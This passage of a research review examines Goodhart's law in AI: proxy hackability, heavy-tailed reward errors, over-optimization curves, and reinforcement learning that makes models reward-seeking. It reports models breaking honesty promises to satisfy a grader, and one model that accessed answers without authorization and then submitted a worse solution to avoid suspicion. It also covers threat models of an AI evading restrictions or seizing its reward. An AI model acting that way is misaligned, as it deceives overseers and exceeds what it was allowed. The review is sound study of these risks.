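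In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed plan. If the robot can also act at random, this proxy becomes hackable, because it scores a 50% chance of cleaning the attic higher than a certainty of cleaning the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

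Skalse and colleagues proved that if the AI can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. But if the AI can choose only from a finite set of policies, and they don't all amount to the same behaviour, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Skalse and colleagues caution that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable even if it disagrees with the true goal only about behaviour that the AI would never discover. For instance, a proxy for washing dishes would give a robot no credit for solving climate change, but this does no harm because the robot is very unlikely to do that by accident while learning. They also wrote that nobody had rigorously established that slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic.

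### From existence to likelihood

Cross and colleagues make a similar concession about their own theorems. They call the goal with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with humanity. They still take the results as a reason to limit optimization, for instance with quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of actions.

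Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the goals that training might produce. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, so one candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to goals that a short computer program can express. But these probabilities can depend heavily on the choice of programming language. Suppose that programs are strings of zeros and ones, and that a goal's probability is the chance that a series of coin flips spells out a program for it. If a program in a second language begins with ten zeros, the computer runs the rest of it in the original language. Otherwise, the computer outputs one particular fatal goal. The second language can express everything the original can, but its prior gives the fatal goal a probability of at least 1,023 in 1,024. If a harmless goal that passes the test were put in the fatal goal's place,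 the chance of a fatal one would drop below one in a thousand.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a common reply, that simplicity priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. This helps less here than in ordinary prediction. If a harmless goal and a fatal one agree on every state that comes up in training, more data of the same kind won't distinguish them, and which is more probable still depends on the choice of language. Evidence about which functions real training methods tend to find might help.

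Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They point out that a trained model almost never satisfies its training objective perfectly, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the search for the best settings stops early. They add that the objective itself imperfectly states what the designers want. They argue that strong optimization therefore plausibly leads by default to a severe failure, in which results on the true goal get worse as the proxy score improves. Because nobody can tell in advance where this failure would begin, they call for a principled limit on optimizing general-purpose AI.

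Maier and colleagues argue convincingly that some error is inevitable, but an error need not be ruinous. For example, a goal that gives its top score to a million survivable states and one fatal state contains an error, yet nearly all of its top-scoring states are survivable, however powerful the optimizer. They reply, in effect, that nobody can distinguish harmless errors from ruinous ones without a mathematical description of the errors. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that ruinous errors are more common than harmless ones.

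### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

The theorems of Cross and colleagues show that for each test there is *some* fatal goal that passes. The fear that motivates much of this work is that *almost every* goal would be fatal. Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson gave that hypothesis a name, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They set out a typical argument for it in four steps:

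1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A goal with errors in it gives an AI reasons to disrupt its environment, because the AI can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People would also object to it, which could give the AI a reason to eliminate them first.
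4. Restrictions on the AI's actions won't prevent this, because a sufficiently powerful AI could get around them.

The paper illustrates the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could rub out the chalk, persuade a person outside the circle to act for it, or turn some of its own parts into a second robot that has no such orders. It might also find a method its designers never imagined, such as manipulating its overseer into withdrawing the order.

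The four-step argument depends mostly on its second step. An imperfect goal leads to ever greater disruption only if the AI keeps gaining from more resources, or from more certainty that it has succeeded. This step also describes a different mechanism from the one in the finite and continuous theorems, where the AI brings about the catastrophe because its goal ranks that state above all others. Here, people die as a side effect of the AI's pursuit of something else, and the AI needn't value their deaths at all.

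### Three versions of the law

How alarming the law is depends on the order of its quantifiers, "for every" and "there is":

- Weak version: for virtually every goal, there is a level of power at which pursuing it causes extinction.
- Uniform version: there is a level of power at which pursuing virtually any goal causes extinction.
- Quantitative version: any claim about how much power is fatal for a given goal, and how this depends on the goal's errors.

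Suppose there are infinitely many goals, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each becomes fatal when k reaches its number. The weak version is true of every goal. The uniform version is false, because even at k = 1,000,000 only the first million goals are fatal and infinitely many remain tolerant. The weak version means that nearly every goal eventually drops out of the survivable region S(k), while the uniform version means that S(k) is almost empty at some particular k.

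If there are finitely many goals, the weak version implies the uniform one, since one can take the highest of the fatal levels. But that level might be far beyond anything an AI could reach, so knowing it wouldn't help people much in judging their own risk.

A quantitative version of the claim would have to distinguish several thresholds. In the railway example where the crash probability starts at one in a million, expected human value peaks at about k = 40 and then falls with further optimization. Beyond about k = 117, people would have been better off with no optimization at all. The crash becomes more likely than not at about k = 127. If the crash stood for extinction, people who could measure expected value accurately would have a long time to notice the decline and stop.

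The weak version could be true even if AI poses no real danger. The fatal level of power may be unattainable, or people may correct the goal before an AI reaches it. They may also choose goals that don't call for extreme optimization. *Extinction Risks from AI* describes the weak version as acceptable even to sceptics of AI risk.

Nobody has proved even that version. Cross and colleagues' results have the form "for every test, there is a fatal goal", which falls far short of showing that virtually every goal is fatal.

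### What a convincing model would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson's main contribution is a list of conditions that a mathematical model must meet to be informative about the four-step argument. They explain the idea with a rocket. If someone argues that a rocket pointing at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the question, however exact it is in other ways. The conditions for models of AI are:

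- The modeller has at least tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy.
- Things that people care about, such as "humans" or "harm", are not basic ingredients of the model.
- The AI can modify or dismantle almost any part of the environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The model includes at least one way around restrictions. There may be other agents for the AI to influence, or it may be able to copy itself. The restrictions may be part of the environment, where the AI can tamper with them, or the environment may work in ways the designers don't know about.

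A rigorous proof also requires that experts can work out nearly the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best. This is the only condition that the real world doesn't meet.

The models of Cross and colleagues and of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are simple enough for proofs, but they fail other conditions. The railway and restaurant examples, and the models built from features or attributes, include what people care about as a basic ingredient. This makes the problem easier to fix than it is in the real world, where designers have no list of everything that matters. A designer at the railway junction can penalize the crash. In the example with two features, an AI told to maximize the smaller of x and y would end up with both at about 3.32, the best possible state.

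The continuous model does better here, because if its states are positions of atoms, a human being is only a complicated pattern among them. It also allows any rearrangement of matter. But rearranging matter requires no resources in this model, so the AI never has a reason to take anything apart for resources, and the model leaves out the second step of the argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does include competition for resources. None of the models contains extinction itself, although one can label a state "extinction", as with the crash.

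All of them fail the condition about restrictions. The AI acts on the world from outside, and nobody in the world resists or helps it. Cross and colleagues instead assume that every state starts with a probability above zero. In the Boltzmann formula, a state that starts at zero stays there at any k, so a railway with a mechanical lock that made the crash impossible would always be safe. The assumption rules out such locks, whereas the fourth step of the argument is meant to explain why they would fail.

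*Extinction Risks from AI* suggests that a model that met all the conditions might be too complicated for anyone to analyse rigorously. Experiments might not settle the question either, because a direct test could require building an AI that would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true. If so, the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that powerful AI is safe, because a proof might be unobtainable whether or not the danger is real. The paper leaves open the possibility that the question could be divided into smaller ones that simpler models can answer.

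## How much optimization is too much, according to theory?

The theorems about fatal goals describe what happens as optimization power grows without limit. Whether a proxy stops being useful at some finite level of optimization, and how soon, depends largely on how often it overrates options, by how much, and whether it overrates bad options more than good ones.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

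Suppose each option's proxy score U is its true value V plus an error X, and the optimizer looks for options with a high U. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts with the simplest case, in which proxy and value follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve). If V and X are independent and have mean zero and the same variance, an option with a proxy score of t has an expected true value of t/2. On average, half of a high score is error, but raising the score from 10 to 20 still raises the expected value from 5 to 10, so no amount of optimization is too much in this case.

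This works because bell curves fall off steeply. Results five standard deviations above average are about 100 times rarer than results four above, so the most likely way to reach a high total is a fairly high value plus a fairly high error. If both have a variance of one, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 than from a value of 0 and an error of 6.

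An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A probability of 1/x³ gives a heavy tail, whereas one that halves with every extra unit gives a light tail. With 1/x³, doubling x divides the probability by eight, whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error and an ordinary value.

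The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones (a rescaled Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom). True value is normally distributed, and the value and both kinds of error have a variance of one.

| Proxy score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
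| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

The proxy with heavy-tailed errors is the better guide up to a score of about 3, which roughly one option in 60 reaches. Beyond that, the expected value of the options it favours falls back towards zero, the average of all the options. Someone who tested both proxies on ordinary options would probably choose the wrong one for strong optimization.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that both patterns hold generally when error and value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected value returns to its starting average as selection gets stronger. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit. The paper calls the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", a name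 that comes from "catastrophic forgetting" in neural networks and doesn't refer to a global catastrophe.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and the language model then learns to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually penalize KL divergence from the original language model to limit the damage from errors in the reward model.

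Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail. If rewards are heavy-tailed under the original model, another model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by making extremely high-scoring outputs slightly less rare. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. A model that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs gains about 15 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.22 bits. A model that scores above a million in one output in 100,000 gains the same 15 with a KL divergence of about 0.0004 bits. If the chance of a reward above x instead halved with every extra unit, either change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 bits.

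If true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps its average close to the original model's, so people gain almost nothing even as the reward rises sharply. This result doesn't require error and value to be independent. If true value is heavy-tailed too, there is no such guarantee, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that average true value could go to minus infinity. The post adds that the model would behave like the original nearly all the time, so people who sampled its outputs might not notice anything wrong.

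The proof shows only that such behaviour exists. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely let reward and divergence grow together, which might still produce good results. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence. Under a cap, a model that makes its errors more extreme must either exploit them less often or produce worse answers the rest of the time. Once the reward is large, worse answers are less of a disadvantage. Two possible remedies are capping the reward and limiting how much more likely any action can become.

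Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by sampling tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with unusually high scores. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. A language model that produced the best text from the search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward for about 19 bits of divergence. So heavy tails probably don't explain the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured in language models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and value are not independent in that setting.

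Heavy tails may be more common in open-ended tasks. Financial returns have them, and AI systems that exploit bugs in physics simulators sometimes produce values thousands of times larger than normal. An agent trained to maximize its expected wealth might do best by taking a tiny chance at hacking its bank account to show more than $10^100, but its owners would not benefit by a comparable amount.

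### Useless and harmful optimization

More optimization can be merely wasteful or it can do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate the two by keeping only the options with the highest proxy scores and measuring the correlation between proxy and true value among those. In weak Goodhart, the correlation falls to about zero, and optimizing further is useless. In strong Goodhart, it becomes negative, and optimizing further is harmful. With independent errors, they found:

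| True value | Error | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Value rises, then levels off (weak) |
| Normal | Normal | Value keeps rising, while the correlation fades very slowly (very weak) |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Value rises, then falls back to its average (strong) |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | The proxy becomes almost perfect |
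| Power law | Power law, thicker tail | The correlation eventually becomes negative (strong) |

A power law is a heavy tail like the 1/x³ example. The correlation becomes negative because power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to do so by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose an option needs a score of 10 to pass. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, while one with a true value of 1 needs only 9. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's settings, errors that reach the required minimum exceed it by two-thirds on average. Among the options that pass, the worthless ones therefore have a higher average score (16.7) than the valuable ones (16.0).

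They derive a rough limit on how selective to be. If the proxy and value have correlation ρ across all options, choosing a top fraction of the options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is just under half of the options, or about one bit of optimization in Yudkowsky's sense. At 0.99, it is the top 14%, or 2.8 bits. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of at least 0.99995.

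These limits are very low, but they apply when errors are thick-tailed and value has a maximum. In one example where value also follows a power law, the limit would be one option in 256, but the harm starts only at about one in four million, and with normal errors it never starts.

### Turning points in reinforcement learning

True value can also rise and then fall without any random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically. An agent's behaviour determines how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and a reward function determines the direction in which reward increases fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the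 proxy's direction from inside the shape at first raises both. When the agent reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

For example, take a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 6). The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. An agent that starts at (1, 1) climbs diagonally until it hits the sloping side at (2, 2). To raise the proxy further, it slides along that side, giving up one unit of x for every two of y, until it reaches (0, 6). The proxy rises from 2 to 4 and then to 6, but the true reward rises from 1 to 2 and then falls to 0.

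In larger problems, the agent hits many sides and turns at each one. Each turn slows its gains in proxy reward, and the slower the gain, the greater the risk that the true reward is falling. Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping early. The designers choose θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. They then stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. Until that point, no true reward within θ of the proxy can have fallen.

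In the triangle, the fastest rate is 1.41 and the rate along the slide is 0.45. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 1, so the agent stops at (2, 2), where it should. But if the true reward had been y, which is just as close to the proxy, stopping there would have given up two-thirds of the available reward. The rule also requires a large enough θ. Designers who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would set a threshold of about 0.25, and the agent would slide to (0, 6).

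Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and another random reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because the researchers generated the rewards at random. It also includes any fall from the peak, even a small one that left true reward well above its starting level. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

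### When errors depend on value

Most of the results about error tails assume that error and value are independent, and this is their weakest point. The assumption fits regressional Goodhart, where the error is random noise, but the worry about powerful AI is mostly about extremal Goodhart, where a proxy fails differently under new conditions. Suppose an AI writes research plans and an expert scores them. The expert's mistakes about ordinary plans may be close to random. But if the AI becomes able to write plans that manipulate the expert, the highest scores may go to manipulative plans, whatever their quality.

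Dependence can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. Kwa and colleagues consider normal values with a variance of one and normal errors with a variance of 4. If the two are independent, an option with a proxy score of t has an expected value of t/5, so selection keeps helping. Now remove the error from every option whose value is below −1 or above 1. The proxy is more accurate than before, but an extremely high score now almost always comes from a middling option with a large error. Expected value stops rising at about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but options near the top of the middling range need less error and so dominate.)

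El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a much worse case, in which expected value goes to minus infinity as optimization gets stronger. Although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, its tail is thickest where value is lowest. Strong selection therefore favors low-value options, because they are the most likely to have extreme errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two kinds of dependence between value and error. If the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error, value still grows without limit as selection strengthens. This offers only limited reassurance, because in a joint normal distribution a proxy that rises with value in the ordinary range does so everywhere, so the model excludes the change of regime that the objection is about. In the other case, large errors tend to come with small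 values, and selection drives value to its minimum. Surprisingly, value reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is thinner.

Theorists have shown that dependent errors can produce almost any result, but they haven't shown which result to expect. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one reader argued that the result then depends entirely on how good the outcomes with extreme errors are. Another concluded that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing".

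*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) avoids the assumption by requiring only that the proxy correlate with true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy can be wildly wrong elsewhere. The paper replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is much more sensitive to rare outcomes becoming common. In the earlier example, where rewards above a million came to make up one output in 100,000, the KL divergence was about 0.0004 bits, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million.

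Suppose proxy and true reward have correlation r, and proxy reward has risen by d standard deviations. Their theorem guarantees that true reward has risen too if the chi-squared divergence from the base policy is below d²/(1 − r²). With r = 0.9 and d = 2, the limit is about 21. They applied a penalty on this divergence in a traffic simulator where autonomous cars, rewarded for average speed, had learned to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. With the penalty, the cars improved on the base policy instead.

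The guarantee applies only to situations that the base policy sometimes reaches, so it can't cover an AI that does something entirely new. It also concerns average reward, so it doesn't rule out rare disasters. A chi-squared divergence of 21 would still allow the probability of a disaster to rise from one in a billion to about one in 7,000.

### What "back to zero" means for survival

In the models with independent errors, zero is the average value of the options before any optimization. Let V again be 1 if humans live and 0 if they die. Selecting on the proxy can then never make survival less likely than it was before selection, because options in which humans live score one point higher for the same error. Suppose half the options are survivable and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Humans survive in 89% of the options that score at least 2. That share falls to 58% for scores of at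 least 10 and 51% for scores of at least 100, but never below 50%. An independent error can therefore lead to extinction only if the average option was already lethal before optimization.

Whether an average outcome is lethal depends on which outcomes are being averaged. For a language model with a KL penalty, the average is over the original model's ordinary behaviour, which people have survived so far. For an AI that could rearrange matter at will, the average might be over every arrangement it could bring about, almost none of which would contain living people.

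*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws a similar distinction. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the right images. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than the first case, in the direction of the second.

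They proved that, under certain assumptions, an objective that judges only outcomes must contain an enormous amount of information about human preferences to keep a fully capable AI from catastrophe. The designers would have to identify a huge number of safe outcomes, because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets outcomes within a cluster share the same value, but the values of different clusters are still unrelated. This seems too pessimistic for survival, since all survivable outcomes include living humans. If designers could specify that feature reliably, they wouldn't need to list the outcomes one by one.

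Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They use a KL penalty to keep the AI close to the harmless baseline, and vary a pressure parameter that works like k in the Boltzmann optimizer. If the equally good baseline policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, then some proxy and some positive level of pressure will give better results than no optimization, however little information the designers can supply. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding that level.

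## What happens in trained AI systems when optimization is turned up?

In experiments with language models, researchers can measure how much optimization toward a proxy is beneficial, because they can choose the true goal and score every answer against it.

### Over-optimization curves

In the standard experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. The gold model compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

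They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers. Both methods gave the same pattern: the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

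Here α reflects how much early optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains. The formulas imply that the score returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence where it peaks for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
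|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 0.90 |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 9.0 bits | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 18.5 bits | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 36.1 bits | 0.00 |

Choosing from 100 answers instead of 1,400 would lose very little here, and going far past the peak would do damage only slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. The last two rows go well beyond that range.

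They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and strong optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger proxies made fewer such errors, so their gold scores peaked higher. A penalty on KL divergence only made training settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping it early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence.

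The more capable language model in this experiment found the proxy's weak points no sooner than the less capable one. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that making a system more capable can have quite different effects from optimizing it harder.

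The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4 judging the quality of answers. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

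### How much data a given amount of optimization needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they had no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain from optimization can't exceed

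σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second term comes from counting. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data doesn't distinguish the remaining answers from average ones, so the optimizer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean.

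Once K reaches the second term, more optimization can't help. Doubling the data raises that limit by at most one bit, so the data must grow exponentially to keep up with optimization. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it could achieve. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M and 57% for a straight line in M. The slow growth is therefore better established than its exact form. The trend persisted when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

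The theorem limits how much optimization can help, but it doesn't predict the fall in true reward after the peak. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward, given the data, so an unfamiliar answer gets an average score. Optimizing such a proxy never lowers true reward on average. The harm in Gao and colleagues' experiments therefore depends on a proxy that tends to give some unfamiliar answers very high scores, which the ideal proxy doesn't do.

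### Extending the curves to stronger systems

Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues did make a successful forecast at 60,000 answers, but only because they had a gold model to fit the curve to. Developers who optimize for real human interests have no such model and can only sample people's judgements.

Developers can divide reinforcement learning into r rounds and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one. If each round covers a distance d/r and follows the same formula as a single round, the total gold score is d(α − β·log d + β·log r), which is β·d·log r higher than for a single round. Gao and colleagues present this as a rough calculation that must fail if the rounds become too short. It also assumes that people can still judge the answers correctly in the last round.

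A stronger system could undermine that assumption. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which the system actively manipulates the proxy, and they warned that their curves might not hold once models could do this. Maier and colleagues add that a deployed system can change the conditions it was trained for, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like. This effect grows with the system's power over its surroundings. In the over-optimization experiments, an answer could affect only its own score.

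The fitted formulas let the gold score fall without limit, but the worst possible result in these experiments is a useless piece of text. The curves are strong evidence that true value can rise and then fall as a system optimizes a learned proxy. They can't be used to estimate the level of power at which humans could no longer survive a goal, because no outcome in them corresponds to human extinction.

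### Do language models stop at a bounded target?

A higher score from a reward model is always better, but many real needs, such as food or body temperature, have a right amount, and too much is as bad as too little. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stay within such limits, using two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played each text-only game ten times, for 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the full history, the current state and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

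In the simplest game, the model has to keep a level within 10 units of a target. It can raise the level or leave it alone, and random changes lower the level by one unit per step on average. The model earns one point for each unit it adds, but when the level is outside that range, it loses 10 points per step for every unit of distance from the target. A model that started at the target and added 10 units every step would be about 18 units too high after two steps. It would then earn 10 points per step and lose about 180.

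The results varied by game, according to Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*:

| Game | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Keep one level near its target | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both often drove one level far past its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One model took too little and the other too much, but neither used it up |
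| Divide 10 units a step between two objectives with diminishing returns | Both often put everything into one objective, though less often when told to balance them |

Some runs went well to the end. In many others, the model played sensibly for tens of steps before it went wrong, and it rarely recovered. The failures began at different steps and affected different objectives, so averages across runs would have hidden them, and the researchers read the logs by hand. Their work is more useful for showing what kinds of failures occur than for estimating how often they occur.

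Pihlakas and colleagues compare the models to runaway optimizers, but if the models were optimizing something, it wasn't the scores they received. In the last game, the two totals start at 110 and 120. If a model put all 10 units into the second objective at every step, then by the end it would earn less than one point from its harvest each step and lose about 500 for the imbalance. A stronger optimizer of those scores would have stopped putting everything into one objective.

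The games show that stating a bounded goal clearly, with full feedback, doesn't ensure that a model will pursue it, but they don't show that strong optimization of a bounded goal exceeds the bound. The researchers suggest that models may revert to maximizing when confused, or that they copy their own recent actions even after the situation has changed. Copying would explain why a model gets stuck, but it fits less well with one model that added more at each step than at the one before. The models succeeded with a single level, which shows that they could wait when waiting was the right move. Results from two small models can't settle whether today's much more capable models still fail in this way.

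Groups of language models can also exhaust a shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups harvested apples that grew back. Human groups typically had apples left at the end, while groups of language-model agents tended to use them all up. The researchers ran a longer, 1,000-step version only with humans, because the agents had consistently run out of apples before step 250. Poor coordination could produce this result as easily as a goal of collecting many apples, but it would be just as harmful to anyone who depended on the supply.

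### More reinforcement learning can change the goal

The definition of S(k) treats an AI's goal and its power as separate, but the reinforcement learning that makes a model more capable can also change its goal.

Stronger optimization may make a model reward-seeking, meaning that it does what it believes its grader (whatever process scores its work) will reward, even if its users or developers want something else. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do the task well. Asking the model to choose between a high score and good work doesn't solve the problem, because a capable model may recognize the question as a test and give the answer it expects the testers to want.

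Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this problem by changing what a model believes. They make two copies of the model and train each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They give both copies the same task, and the difference in behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader.

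They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish some coding work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
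|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward.

A second set of tests used trivial choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, so more training didn't simply make the model more responsive to everything it had read. But the trend was much stronger in some evaluations than in others, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a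 model may do in some kinds of settings and not others.

They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. On average, changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points before that training and by 86 points afterwards.

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward earns high scores in many different environments, so training has many chances to reinforce this strategy. The usual remedy for a bad proxy, adding training examples in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior, may fail here because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward also scores well on the new examples.

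Models have also begun to behave in ways that the over-optimization curves don't show and that Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for. Højmark and colleagues cite an episode from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

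Whether humans would survive a powerful reward-seeker depends mainly on what it would do once its grader was absent or could no longer influence it. Højmark and colleagues argue that developers' intentions would then no longer guide its behaviour, and that in the extreme it might try to seize control of the reward process. Their experiments support the first step of that argument, that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader. They don't test the rest, and breaking a promise in a coding exercise is much less serious than endangering human life.

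### Coherent and erratic failures

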